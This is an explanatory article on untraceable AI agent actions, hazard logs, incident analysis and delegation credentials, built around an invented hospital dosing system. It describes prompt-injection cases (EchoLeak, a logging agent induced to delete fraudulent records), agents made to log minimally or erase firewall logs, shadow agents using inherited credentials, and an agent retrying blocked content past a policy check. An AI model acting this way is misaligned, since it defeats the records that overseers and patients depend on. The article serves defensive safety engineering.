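# Untraceable AI agent actions in hazard logs and incident analysis

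## Hazard logs, incident analysis and AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses some of its own steps and carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment service. An agent's action is untraceable when no record links it to the party that acted, the authority behind it and the inputs that led to it. Security specialists know the problem from threat catalogues, which are published lists of ways a kind of system can be attacked or fail. These catalogues list it alongside repudiation, in which a party denies an action and no record can prove that the party acted. Safety engineers face the same problem in two older tasks, keeping a hazard log and analysing incidents, because both depend on knowing what a system did.

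### What a hazard log holds

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm. A hazard log is the controlled record of a system's hazards, the mitigations (measures that make a hazard, or the harm from it, less likely or less severe), the evidence for these, and each hazard's status. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) has a detailed public procedure for keeping one, *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), which is part of ASEMS, its online guidance on the safety of the equipment it buys. The procedure covers accidents that could happen as well as those that already have. According to ASEMS, some people find the name misleading because the log also contains accident sequences, risk evaluations and the reasons for accepting a risk.

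The name "hazard log" can also mislead when software is involved, because an agent's logs are a different kind of record. People write the entries in a hazard log to describe what could go wrong, while software components write an agent's logs as it runs, storing a series of event records. A hazard-log entry cites the agent's logs as evidence for a mitigation, so missing records leave the case for that mitigation incomplete.

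SMP11 suggests a log in five parts: an introduction that describes the system and its scope of use, accident data, hazard data, a statement of the system's current risk class, and a journal of entries. Each hazard gets a unique reference and a description of the functions or components, and their states, that make up the hazard. The entry also gives the severity of the related accident, the probability targets, whether the risk needs further reduction, and a cross-reference to the full hazard analysis. It either describes the action the team has taken and refers to the design documents that changed, or justifies taking no action.

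In an invented example, a hospital uses two AI agents to change medication doses. A clinician instructs a planning agent, which instructs an ordering agent, which calls the pharmacy system. The hazard is a dose changed without a clinician's approval. The mitigation is an approval gate, software that holds each change until a clinician has approved that dose for that patient. The hospital runs a trial of 3,000 dose changes and intends to use the trial's records as evidence that the gate works. A shortened hazard log entry might look like this.

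| Field | Entry in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The pharmacy system applies a dose change that no clinician approved |
| Accident it can lead to | A patient receives a harmful dose |
| Possible causes | The ordering agent reaches the pharmacy system by a route without the gate; the gate accepts an approval for a different dose; the gate fails and lets changes through |
| Mitigation | Approval gate in front of the pharmacy system |
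| Owner of the mitigation | The hospital's software team |
| Evidence | Records of the 3,000 dose changes in the trial, with the approval for each |
| Status | Open, awaiting confirmation of the mitigation |

The owner in this entry is responsible only for the gate, not the whole hazard. ASEMS explains that a hazard usually has several controls of different types, so each control gets its own owner. For example, a contractor might own a design change, and a training authority might own a course topic.

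ASEMS's *Hazard Log*, a shorter guide in the same collection, gives three examples of what the status field can show: an entry that someone has just opened, one that awaits confirmation of mitigation actions, and one whose risk is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Best practice is to keep a hazard open until someone has confirmed that all the mitigation actions are complete, so installing the approval gate would not be enough to close the entry. Closing a hazard means deciding, based on evidence, that its mitigations are in place and that the remaining risk is acceptable. As an exception, under SMP11 a military team may, following strict guidelines, declare a risk ALARP while some mitigation measures are outstanding. SMP11 does not allow teams to delete entries. A team that no longer considers a hazard relevant closes the entry, marks it "out of scope" or "not considered credible",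 and records why.

Only the hazard log administrator can add, edit or close entries; everyone else has read-only access. The administrator may work for the main contractor, the Ministry's delivery team or a third party, and the log can change hands as a project moves from development into service. A Project Safety Committee reviews the log regularly. According to ASEMS's *SMP02. Safety Committee*, the committee brings together the people with safety responsibilities and others with relevant knowledge or authority, and is meant to hear dissenting views. The Ministry takes the traceability of the log itself seriously, partly because courts may examine it. Under SMP11, records should be "accurate, attributable, up to date and complete".

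A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) describes the hazard log as a key part of the safety case, and SMP11 treats it as the primary source of the case's arguments.

All this comes from defence equipment, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that it largely carries over to AI. AI developers already publish evaluations and descriptions of risks and mitigations, so they think the field is well placed to keep hazard logs. They are more critical of the safety cases that researchers have so far sketched for the most capable AI systems. Most of these justify a decision to deploy after development has ended, whereas safety engineers build the argument from the first design decisions until the system is retired. Feakins,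 Habli and Morgan also expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly for systems that do not behave the same way each time.

Engineers can inspect and test the approval gate like any other piece of software. It is harder to establish by inspection whether every dose change goes through the gate, because the agents choose some of their own steps and may choose differently on the next run. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from records of what the agents did.

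### What incident analysis is for

Incident analysis is the search for the causes of an event that did harm or nearly did. The policy clauses that accompany SMP11 require teams to investigate accidents and incidents, look for ways to make a recurrence less likely or less harmful, and use their records to keep their risk assessments valid. ASEMS's *In-Service Safety Management System* (2021) lists incident reporting, investigation and corrective action among the arrangements for equipment in use, along with maintaining the hazard log and the safety case.

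An investigation can therefore reopen a closed hazard. SMP11 calls for updating the hazard log whenever a relevant incident occurs. If the hospital has closed its hazard and a patient then receives a dose that no clinician approved, the confirmation that the gate works no longer holds. The entry has to be reopened, because a hazard stays open until its mitigations are confirmed. The consequences for the safety case may be greater. When evidence undermines an accepted argument, ASEMS says the validity of the whole case should be questioned, and it mentions taking the system out of service as a possible outcome.

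Correcting the mitigation is harder than reopening the entry, because the hospital has to know which cause was at work. It needs to change the ordering agent's access if the agent got around the gate, or change the gate itself if the gate matched an approval to the wrong dose.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, examined EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot's language model reveal private data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. From the published advisories, Ezell and colleagues could identify likely factors in the system's design, its context and the model's processing of the email. They could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands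 from the user's requests or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Those two failures would plausibly need different repairs. To find out which occurred, and to judge whether Microsoft's patch was adequate, investigators would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning text, the outputs, and documentation of the defences before and after the patch.

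### Where an agent run can leave records

An agent has several components, and each can have its own log. The language model takes in text and produces text. The scaffolding is ordinary code that assembles the model's input, reads its output and passes requests to the tools. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store the inputs and outputs of every component by default, with timestamps and identifiers for the user, session and component. A trace is the record of one whole run, including its prompts, reasoning text, tool calls and results.

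The model acts on the pharmacy system only through its scaffolding. It produces text that requests a tool, the scaffolding makes the call, and the result goes into the model's next input. The traces described in OpenAI's developer documentation follow this loop. One type of entry covers a single model response, with its input, its output and, when recorded, the model used. Another covers a tool call and its result. In the invented hospital, a single dose change provides at least seven opportunities to write a record.

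| Step | What happens | What a record could contain | Who could write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The clinician asks the planning agent to review a patient's dose | The clinician's identity, the text of the request, the time | The planning agent's scaffolding |
| Plan | The planning agent's model produces reasoning text and a proposed dose | The model's full input and output, the model version | The planning agent's scaffolding |
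| Handoff | The planning agent instructs the ordering agent | Sender, receiver, the instruction, a reference to the clinician's request | Both agents' scaffolding |
| Order | The ordering agent's model requests a call to the pharmacy system | The model's full input, the exact drug, patient and dose requested | The ordering agent's scaffolding |
| Approval | The gate presents the change to a clinician and waits | Who approved or refused, the exact dose presented, the time | The gate |
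| Tool call | The gate releases the call to the pharmacy system | The credential used, the arguments of the call, a reference to the approval | The gate and the pharmacy system |
| Result | The pharmacy system changes the dose or returns an error | The dose before and after, any error, the time | The pharmacy system and the ordering agent's scaffolding |

Whether these records exist depends on what each supplier has built, and the formats are still changing. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its own activity, has published *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a format for model calls, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a companion for agents. Both are marked "Development". Under the companion, suppliers whose products follow an earlier version should keep producing that version by default. Two agents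 from different suppliers may therefore describe the same kind of event in different fields.

Some steps in the table are more likely to be missing than others. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists the actions that an auditor needs to see: tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations from one agent to another. Its survey of existing approaches found that current traces rarely represent retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs as identifiable phases. It is a position paper, and a hospital that designed its own records could do better. But the hospital's evidence depends most on the handoff and the approval.

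When a log omits a handoff between agents, readers can't trace an action back to where it began. In an example from Nian and colleagues, one agent delegates a task to another, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log records the second agent's call but does not mention the first agent. In the hospital, the equivalent log would name the ordering agent but not the planning agent or the clinician who made the request.

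Without an approval record, an auditor cannot tell whether an action was legitimate. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log omits that a policy check blocked the first version of the email, that the agent tried again with altered content, and that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the query and the email cannot distinguish an orderly run from a retry that got around the policy.

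Records can also be too sparse to use. A log may show that an agent called a database but omit the query and the data returned. For the hospital, an entry showing that the ordering agent called the pharmacy system would be of little help without the dose. Reasoning text can expose a false assumption or an undesirable plan, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the process that produced the model's action.

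The hospital requires a clinician's approval before any dose change. A machine can check a rule like this against the logs, and Nian and colleagues allow the check three outcomes: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the rule is undecidable because the surviving records show neither. They prove that if a rule depends on a certain field, and none of the steps that could have supplied that field recorded it, the rule is undecidable however many other events the log contains. If the pharmacy system kept full details of all 3,000 dose changes but no record anywhere identified the approvers, the trial would not establish compliance for any of the changes.

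Even one gap in the record of a dose change is hard to interpret. Perhaps nobody approved the change, or perhaps a clinician did and the gate failed to record it. Nian and colleagues treat the general problem of distinguishing a phase that did not occur from one that left no record as an open measurement problem, which explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might resolve. During the trial, the hospital has to decide whether such a case counts against the gate. After an injury, the clinician may deny having approved the dose, and the hospital may be unable to confirm or refute the denial. What can the hospital still verify about its mitigation, and still explain about an incident, when some of these records are missing?

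## What threat catalogues say about untraceable agent actions

Security engineers used the term "repudiation" for disputed actions long before AI agents existed. It is one of the six kinds of threat whose initials spell STRIDE, a checklist that originated at Microsoft in the late 1990s: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A design team considers whether each kind could occur in each part of a system. In a typical case of repudiation, a customer orders a bank transfer and then claims that someone else ordered it. The bank usually defends itself with a record that ties the transfer to the customer, such as a digital signature or an audit log that the customer cannot edit.

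Repudiation in this sense involves a person who knows the truth and denies it, but with agents there may be no such person. Suppose the invented hospital finds that a patient's dose changed overnight. The clinician remembers asking for a review but not approving a dose, and the suppliers of the two agents have no reason to think either malfunctioned. Everyone is honest, but the hospital still cannot establish who or what authorised the change.

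Running the agents again would not establish what happened. The Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn in joint guidance that agents may act differently even when the prompts appear identical, because the model's behaviour is partly random and its context varies. Agents may also start secondary tasks or create sub-agents that their operators do not see. The hospital therefore has to rely on whatever the components recorded at the time.

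### OWASP's entry T8

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of 17 threats to agents, includes a detailed entry on untraceable actions. OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. According to OWASP (2025), companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft now refer to the catalogue or embed it in their products.

OWASP's entry T8, "Repudiation & Untraceability", covers cases where people cannot trace or account for an agent's actions because too little is logged or the agent's decisions are not transparent enough. A longer version of the definition adds that, as a result, auditors struggle to check decisions, organisations struggle to assign accountability, and malicious activity is harder to detect. Neither version requires anyone to deny an action, so the idea of repudiation appears mainly in the title.

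The definition covers both missing records and unexplained model decisions, which need different fixes. Engineers can add a record of a tool call if the scaffolding does not already keep one. More logging only partly helps explain why a model chose a dose, because its reasoning text may not reveal the reason. The hospital could record every dose, approval and credential and still not know why the planning agent proposed ten times the usual amount. This matters little for the hazard in the hospital's log, since a good record can show whether a clinician approved the dose, but it would matter a great deal to an investigator who wanted to stop the agent from proposing such doses.

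OWASP illustrates T8 with three scenarios, two of which require an attacker. In "Financial Transaction Obfuscation", the attacker exploits weak logging in an AI-driven financial system and manipulates its records, so that unauthorised transactions are recorded incompletely or not at all. In "Security System Evasion", the attacker crafts interactions that make a security agent act with minimal or obscured logging, so investigators cannot reconstruct the events.

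The threat "Compliance Violation Concealment" involves no attacker. An AI system in a regulated industry produces incomplete audit trails because its logging fails systematically, so nobody can verify whether its decisions complied with the rules. This is a case of what Nian and colleagues call an undecidable rule. The threat's title is odd, because nobody in the description conceals anything and the description does not establish that a violation took place.

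A team judges likelihood differently depending on whether there is an attacker. For an attack, the team has to ask who would want to hide a transaction and what access they would need. A logging failure can happen without anyone intending it. If the gate's software never stores the approver's name, for example, an engineer could find the gap on the first day of the trial by reading one record. OWASP gives no frequencies, but logging failures are probably more common than attacks, given the gaps that Nian and colleagues found in current traces.

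Protecting stored logs against alteration would help against an attacker who edits the records of financial transactions, but it would not supply the security agent's missing records or complete the regulated company's audit trails, because the software never wrote those records.

In one of OWASP's worked examples, a company uses agents to process employees' expense claims, and one of them is a logging agent. An attacker uses prompt injection (planting instructions in material that an agent reads) to get fraudulent transactions removed from the logs. The hospital would create the same weakness if it let a language model decide which events belong in the audit log. Ordinary code that copies each call as it passes is not open to this particular attack, because it does not interpret the text it copies.

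To mitigate T8, OWASP recommends comprehensive logging, cryptographic verification, enriched metadata and real-time monitoring, with signed logs that nobody can alter. A more detailed playbook adds two measures that suit the approval gate. It advises organisations to log each time a person overrides an agent's recommendation and look for patterns among reviewers, and to flag high-risk decisions that are first denied and later approved under suspicious conditions. To flag such decisions, the hospital's gate would have to record refusals as well as approvals. Otherwise, if one clinician refused a dose and another approved it four minutes later, the log would show only a normal approval.

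OWASP does not define "comprehensive" or "enriched" for T8, so a supplier could claim to meet these recommendations with a log that omits the approver.

### Related entries in the same catalogue

Several other OWASP entries describe ways to lose traceability, although their titles are about privileges, identities, code and communication. The table applies four of these entries to the hospital.

| OWASP entry | What OWASP describes | What it could mean for the hospital's records |
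|---|---|---|
| T3, Privilege Compromise | An attacker creates a "shadow agent" that inherits legitimate credentials and operates undetected | The pharmacy system records a familiar credential, and nobody knows that an extra agent used it |
| T9, Identity Spoofing & Impersonation | An attacker performs sensitive actions under another user's identity, which makes that user liable | The approval record names a clinician who approved nothing |
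| T11, Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks (RCE is remote code execution) | An attacker manipulates an agent that manages infrastructure into generating scripts that extract secrets and disable logging | Dose changes continue after the records stop |
| T16, Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse | Attackers exploit the protocols that agents use to communicate; OWASP recommends logging all messages between agents and all tool calls | Without the messages, nobody can check whether the ordering agent received a genuine instruction or a forged one |

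T3 and T9 are in one respect worse than a missing record, because nothing looks wrong. Repudiation in STRIDE is a false denial that a good record would expose, whereas under T9 a clinician may truthfully deny approving a dose even though the record lists her as the approver. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a similar example in which an organisation grants a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, modifies contracts and approves payments. Detection is delayed because the attacker took every action under the agent's trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate.

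To catch this problem, a hospital has to know how the name got into the approver field, not only that the field has one. How it got there depends on how the agents obtain and pass on their credentials.

The attack under T11 requires someone to get hidden commands into generated code, but an agent can also destroy records through its ordinary permissions. In another example from the Australian guidance, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The insider is not in the privileged IT group, but the agent does both because it has broad write access and nothing checks who is asking.

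### How other catalogues treat the problem

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in the same month as the current version of the threat catalogue. OWASP (2025) says the list covers the most critical security risks and is based on work with more than 100 experts. T8 has no entry of its own in it. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) presents all ten entries: goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the work on the list, includes logging only among the mitigations, advising readers to log everything with provenance so that auditors and incident responders can use it.

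Another entry may still cover the threat. According to *Cascading failures in agentic AI*, a guide from the security company Adversa AI, OWASP maps the entry on cascading failures to T8 and to T5, which concerns false information that spreads between agents. A fault becomes harder to trace as it passes through more agents, but an action can be untraceable without a cascade. For example, one ordering agent could change a dose through an unlogged route.

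OWASP still lists "Agent Untraceability" as a separate entry in AIVSS, its scoring project for AI vulnerabilities. The Top 10 may have no separate entry for it because a short list of critical risks naturally focuses on what attackers do, and a missing record is usually a condition that makes other failures harder to find. A hospital that built its hazard log from the Top 10 alone would find no entry that would lead it to check whether its approval records exist.

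Novack (2025) instead extends STRIDE in *Agentic AI Security*, adding "Lack of Accountability" and "Misunderstanding" to the six existing categories. The article appears on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, but it is a proposal from the security vendor Aiceberg, not an official Alliance taxonomy. A lack of accountability occurs when actions take place without clear governance or ownership, making it difficult to determine who is responsible.

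Disputed responsibility is a different problem from untraceability, though the two often occur together. The hospital might have a complete record of a dose change but still disagree with the clinician and both suppliers about who is responsible for it. It might also have a rule that makes the approving clinician responsible, but no record of which clinician approved the change. Novack lists mitigations for seven OWASP threats that he thinks need novel controls, and T8 is not among them. He counts logging among the proven controls that organisations have long used. That seems right for recording tool calls, but it is less convincing for a chain of agents, where each component can have a good log and nobody can connect the logs.

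The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners treat that chain as the central difficulty. Under "accountability risks", they note that the architecture of agent systems can obscure what caused an action. In their example, several agents work together to approve payments or update records, and an error occurs. Because each agent made a limited decision and the logs are fragmented, the organisation struggles to determine which component or design choice caused the error. Tools may also operate outside the part of the system that is monitored, in which case even complete agent logs would omit what the tools did.

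The agencies are also more cautious than Sotiropoulos about log volume. They recommend comprehensive logs, but note that long reasoning chains and large amounts of context produce very large, often repetitive and loosely structured logs that are hard to extract anything useful from. They are more cautious about deployment too, and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude changing medication doses.

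### Where untraceability belongs in a hazard log

Threat catalogues do not explain how to enter T8 in a hazard log. A safety team could record it as a separate hazard, as a cause of other hazards, or as a condition on closing any hazard whose evidence comes from records the system writes as it operates.

The reasons for a separate hazard are mainly administrative. The entry would have a reference, an owner and a status. Under SMP11, nobody could delete it, and someone would have to confirm that the logging worked before the administrator closed it. A single entry could also cover every agent in the hospital.

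The severity field is hard to fill in because a missing approval record does not lead to any particular accident. The patient may have received the right dose. The team could enter the worst accident that any of the agents might cause, but the entry would then repeat the severity of the other hazards without describing how a patient could be harmed.

Listing a traceability gap as a separate hazard makes sense when the gap can cause harm by itself. If clinicians rely on the record to see a patient's current dose, an unrecorded increase could lead one of them to order the same increase again. A false record could also lead the hospital to discipline a clinician for a dose she never approved. The harm to the clinician belongs in the log only if the log covers harm to careers and legal interests as well as physical harm.

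The case for treating untraceability as a cause comes from safety engineering. The Australian guidance recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for agent systems. In STPA, analysts draw a system as controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, then look for ways missing or wrong feedback could lead a controller to issue an unsafe command or fail to intervene when necessary.

Suppose a duty pharmacist at the hospital watches a live list of dose changes and can suspend the ordering agent. At two in the morning a fault opens a route around the approval gate, and calls on that route leave no record. The pharmacist sees nothing unusual on the list and does not intervene. By morning nine patients have received wrong doses. If the first change had appeared on the list, the pharmacist could have stopped the agent then. The fault opened the route, but the missing records are one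 of the causes of the other eight errors. OWASP gives a simpler example in which an attacker erases a home security system's logs of unauthorised access, so nobody detects a break-in.

This reasoning holds only if somebody would have seen the record in time and could have acted on it. The Australian guidance warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. If the pharmacist reviewed the list once a week, better records would not have helped any of the nine patients, though they might have helped later patients.

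The remaining option is for the hospital not to close a hazard based on runtime records until someone has confirmed that those records are sufficient to decide whether the mitigation worked. This fits the practice of keeping a hazard open until someone confirms its mitigations. It also avoids the severity problem, because the condition applies to a hazard that already has a severity. And it covers approval records that nobody watches live, which an analysis of feedback to operators could easily miss.

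The condition should apply only where the evidence depends on such records. If the pharmacy system had a fixed maximum dose, engineers could confirm the limit without a trace of every agent run, by inspecting the code and checking that it rejects excessive doses. A closure condition can also keep several hazards open at once without making anyone responsible for repairing the logs, so the team would have to assign that work separately.

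An engineer might object that logging doesn't prevent harm. A perfectly recorded overdose still harms the patient, so why should a log of hazards and mitigations cover record-keeping at all?

The objection is correct about a log that nobody uses. The hospital should not list "comprehensive logging" as a mitigation for the dose hazard unless it can specify who or what reads the records, how quickly, and what they can do in response. With the pharmacist in place, the records are part of a mitigation because they can limit how many patients are harmed.

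But the objection does not apply to the closure condition, which does not assume that logging protects anyone. The gate protects the patients, and the records are the hospital's evidence that dose changes went through the gate and that a clinician approved each one. If the hospital turned off logs that nobody was watching, its patients would be no less safe that day, but it would have no basis for claiming that the gate had worked, and it needs to make that claim to close a hazard.

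The closure condition is therefore the best default for hazards that depend on runtime records. A team should also enter untraceability as a cause wherever the mitigations include live oversight, and as a separate hazard only where a missing or false record can itself lead to harm. In the invented hospital, the entries might look like this.

| Form of entry | Possible wording | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
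| Condition on closure | "Do not close until the trial records identify the approving clinician, patient and exact dose for every change" | The evidence for a mitigation comes from runtime records |
| Cause of another hazard | "The duty pharmacist receives no record of a dose change and does not suspend the ordering agent" | Someone relies on the records to intervene |
| Separate hazard | "The patient's record shows a dose that differs from the dose in force" | People make further decisions from the record |

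The wording of the closure condition also limits how much the hospital has to keep. To show that a clinician approved a dose, the hospital needs a few accurate fields for every change. It does not need every intermediate prompt, although an investigator might want those later. The patient and the dose are straightforward to record because the pharmacy system needs both to make the change, but the clinician's identity is harder because the system can make the change without it.

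## How delegation obscures who acted

The pharmacy system will change a dose for any caller that presents a valid credential, a secret such as a password, key or token that the system accepts as proof of identity. When people and software act through one another, one party often uses another's credential, so the name in the log may belong to someone who did not make the change. How the hospital arranges this delegation strongly affects what an investigator can learn afterwards.

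In the invented hospital, Dr Mensah asks the planning agent to review the dose for patient 4417. The planning agent proposes raising it from 40 mg to 60 mg and instructs the ordering agent, which calls the pharmacy system. Once a clinician approves the change, the approval gate passes the call on with the ordering agent's credential. The two agents and the pharmacy system each write a log line, and the gate keeps its own record.

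### A shared service account

A service account belongs to software rather than a person. In the simplest arrangement, both agents use the same one.

```
planning agent   09:02:11  user=svc-agents  propose  patient=4417  60mg
ordering agent   09:02:19  user=svc-agents  order    patient=4417  60mg
pharmacy system  09:06:40  user=svc-agents  change   patient=4417  40mg to 60mg
```

The pharmacy system's line shows only that a program with the account's credential changed the dose. That program could be the ordering agent, the planning agent or a forgotten old script. Dr Mensah's name does not appear. An investigator could match the lines by patient, dose and time, but if two clinicians requested reviews for the same patient within a few minutes, the investigator could not tell from the match whose request led to the change. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that attackers can steal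 credentials that agents share or that never change. A thief's calls would look the same as the agents'.

### A borrowed user token

A token is a block of data, usually signed, that a program presents to a system to gain access. Suppose both agents reuse the token that Dr Mensah received when she signed in.

```
planning agent   09:02:11  user=a.mensah  propose  patient=4417  60mg
ordering agent   09:02:19  user=a.mensah  order    patient=4417  60mg
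pharmacy system  09:06:40  user=a.mensah  change   patient=4417  40mg to 60mg
```

This log names a person, but the pharmacy system would have written the same line if Dr Mensah had typed the change herself. An investigator can conclude that the system accepted the call as hers, but not that she made it. Someone who did not know about the agents would probably blame her. OWASP describes the same false attribution under T9, although no attacker is involved here. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine says that both shared service accounts and borrowed user tokens make attribution difficult.

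Hiding an agent behind ordinary credentials can also contribute to the harm itself. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with credentials that do not specify its limitations. The portal treats the agent as a physician and gives it a patient's full records, including a video the agent cannot process. The agent diagnoses the patient from the text alone, and the physician overlooks its standard caveat about unused information.

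### A token that names the user and the agent

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets one online service use a person's data at another, as when a calendar reads flight bookings from an airline. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) extends the standard so that a program can trade one token for another at an authorization server, which issues tokens.

An AI agent can act for a person through impersonation or delegation. If an agent that orders medication impersonates Dr Mensah, it receives her rights within a defined context, and the pharmacy system cannot distinguish it from her. This happens when the agent borrows her token. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it is acting for her.

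A program requesting a token must submit a subject token, which identifies the person it represents, and may add an actor token, which identifies the party that will act. A request without an actor token is valid but can only produce impersonation, not delegation. Even when a request includes both tokens, the authorization server decides whether the token it issues names both parties. Support for RFC 8693 therefore does not guarantee that the issued token will name the agent.

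When it does appear, the token has a "sub" field for the subject and an "act" field for the actor. Further "act" fields nested inside that one identify earlier actors, with the earliest in the innermost field. The ordering agent's token would include the following.

```
{ "sub": "a.mensah",
  "act": { "sub": "ordering-agent",
           "act": { "sub": "planning-agent" } } }
```

If each component copies these fields into its log, the lines look like this, with "prior" marking the earlier actor.

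```
planning agent   09:02:11  sub=a.mensah  act=planning-agent  propose  patient=4417  60mg
ordering agent   09:02:19  sub=a.mensah  act=ordering-agent  prior=planning-agent  order   patient=4417  60mg
pharmacy system  09:06:40  sub=a.mensah  act=ordering-agent  prior=planning-agent  change  patient=4417  40mg to 60mg
```

An investigator can now conclude that the call was made with the ordering agent's credential on Dr Mensah's behalf. The planning agent's part is less certain. Under RFC 8693, earlier actors are "informational only", and the pharmacy system must ignore them when it decides whether to allow a call. A missing or wrong entry for the planning agent would not make a call fail, so the error might go unnoticed until an investigation.

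The standard also has no common rules for preserving or validating the chain over several exchanges, as Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. One supplier's software might keep the planning agent's name while another's drops it. If the pharmacy system logs only the "sub" field, its log entry will identify only Dr Mensah, as it did with the borrowed token.

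### Four questions about one action

Suppose the investigator learns more about the change. Dr Mensah asked for the review, but her colleague Dr Lind approved the 60 mg dose at the gate. The hospital runs twelve copies of the ordering agent, and the seventh made the call. The planning agent proposed 60 mg because a laboratory had put another patient's kidney result in the report. No single identity field could record all these facts.

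| Question | True answer | Shared account | Borrowed token | Token naming both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent instance acted? | The seventh copy of the ordering agent | Unknown | Unknown; the log points to Dr Mensah | The ordering agent, but not which copy |
| Who authorised the dose? | Dr Lind | Only the gate's record can show this | Only the gate's record can show this | Only the gate's record can show this |
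| Who gave the instruction? | Dr Mensah, through the planning agent | Unknown | Dr Mensah appears, but as if she had made the change | Probably Dr Mensah, through the planning agent |
| Whose input shaped the action? | The laboratory | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The answer is only "probably Dr Mensah" because OAuth allows access to continue after the user has left. An agent whose token is still valid could start a task she never requested, and the "sub" field would still contain her name.

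Nian and colleagues write that recent work on delegation addresses who is permitted to act, but that tracing an outcome back through a chain of agents to whoever caused it remains largely unsolved.

### What three handoffs do to the link

The gate's record identifies Dr Lind, but the hospital still has to match that record to a line in the pharmacy system's log. Suppose it does this with a reference number for Dr Mensah's original request. The number has to stay intact through three handoffs: from Dr Mensah to the planning agent, from the planning agent to the ordering agent, and from the ordering agent through the gate to the pharmacy system.

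If each handoff preserves the number 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three preserve it in 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94.1 percent, of cases. The hospital could then tie about 2,824 of the trial's 3,000 dose changes to an approval, but not the other 176. Clinicians may have approved all 176, but the hospital cannot show it, which will matter when it tries to close the hazard.

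The 98 percent figure is illustrative. The assumption that handoffs fail independently matters less than which dose changes are affected. The number of changes without a link would range from 60, if all three handoffs failed on the same changes, to 180, if the failures never coincided. If software mostly drops the number when a call fails and the agent tries again, the gaps will be concentrated in the runs that most need checking.

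Each handoff would have to preserve the approval number about 99.99 percent of the time for the expected number of unlinked changes to fall below one. It would be easier to shorten the path by having the gate attach its own approval number to the call. That would leave only one handoff, and at 98 percent about 60 changes would lack a link. The pharmacy system could also reject any call without an approval number. Someone would then have to resubmit those 60 calls, but every dose the system applied would be linked to its approval.

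### Identifiers for agent instances

An approval number doesn't identify which of the twelve ordering agents acted. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose an identifier for each instance of an AI system. For a chatbot, an instance is roughly one chat session. They consider existing identifiers too coarse. User accounts distinguish only between users, and keys for calling a service usually identify a user or device. An attacker can also copy a system's name into a request. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that network addresses may not reliably identify an instance either. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) assigns a separate identifier to every copy of an agent and to every run of a short-lived agent, even one that lasts only seconds.

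Chan, Kolt and colleagues also suggest linking each instance's identifier to those of the instances that created it. If the planning agent started a new ordering agent for each task, an investigator could follow the link back to the exact planning run. But the companies that run AI systems cannot detect every new instance, and a user can avoid the link by copying old inputs into a new session. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) noted a lack of methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent.

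A hospital has more control over its own systems. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, keeping a registry of trusted agents, refusing access to any agent or key not in it, and regularly comparing the registry with the agents running.

Identifiers can still mislead, because an attacker could alter one in transit, forge one in the issuer's name, or attach a genuine one to a different instance. Digital signatures help prevent forgery, but preventing the last attack requires a verifiable link between the identifier and each output. Chan, Kolt and colleagues warn that investigators should probably not treat identifiers as their only or conclusive evidence, because a compromised identifier could lead to false accusations.

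Their case for identifiers rests on hypothetical scenarios. In one, about agents that make scam calls, they cautiously conclude that identifiers would save investigators time but might not help them find anything they couldn't have found otherwise. The hospital has a more practical reason to use instance identifiers, because without them an investigator could not tell which of the twelve agents' traces to read.

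### Signed delegation

South and colleagues address a different gap, the lack of proof that a person gave an agent its authority. Their design extends OpenID Connect, which adds sign-in to OAuth and provides an ID token with information about the user. Dr Mensah would sign in with an OpenID provider, which verifies her identity, and register the agent there. She would then sign a delegation token that refers to her ID token and to an agent-ID token describing the agent. The delegation token would also specify when it expires or how to revoke it, and could limit what the agent may do. The pharmacy system would check all three tokens before granting access.

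The user's signature is the main advantage over RFC 8693, where the authorization server decides whether the token names the agent. If Dr Mensah later denied authorising the ordering agent, the hospital could present a token she had signed, which would be strong evidence against her denial provided nobody else could have used her signing key.

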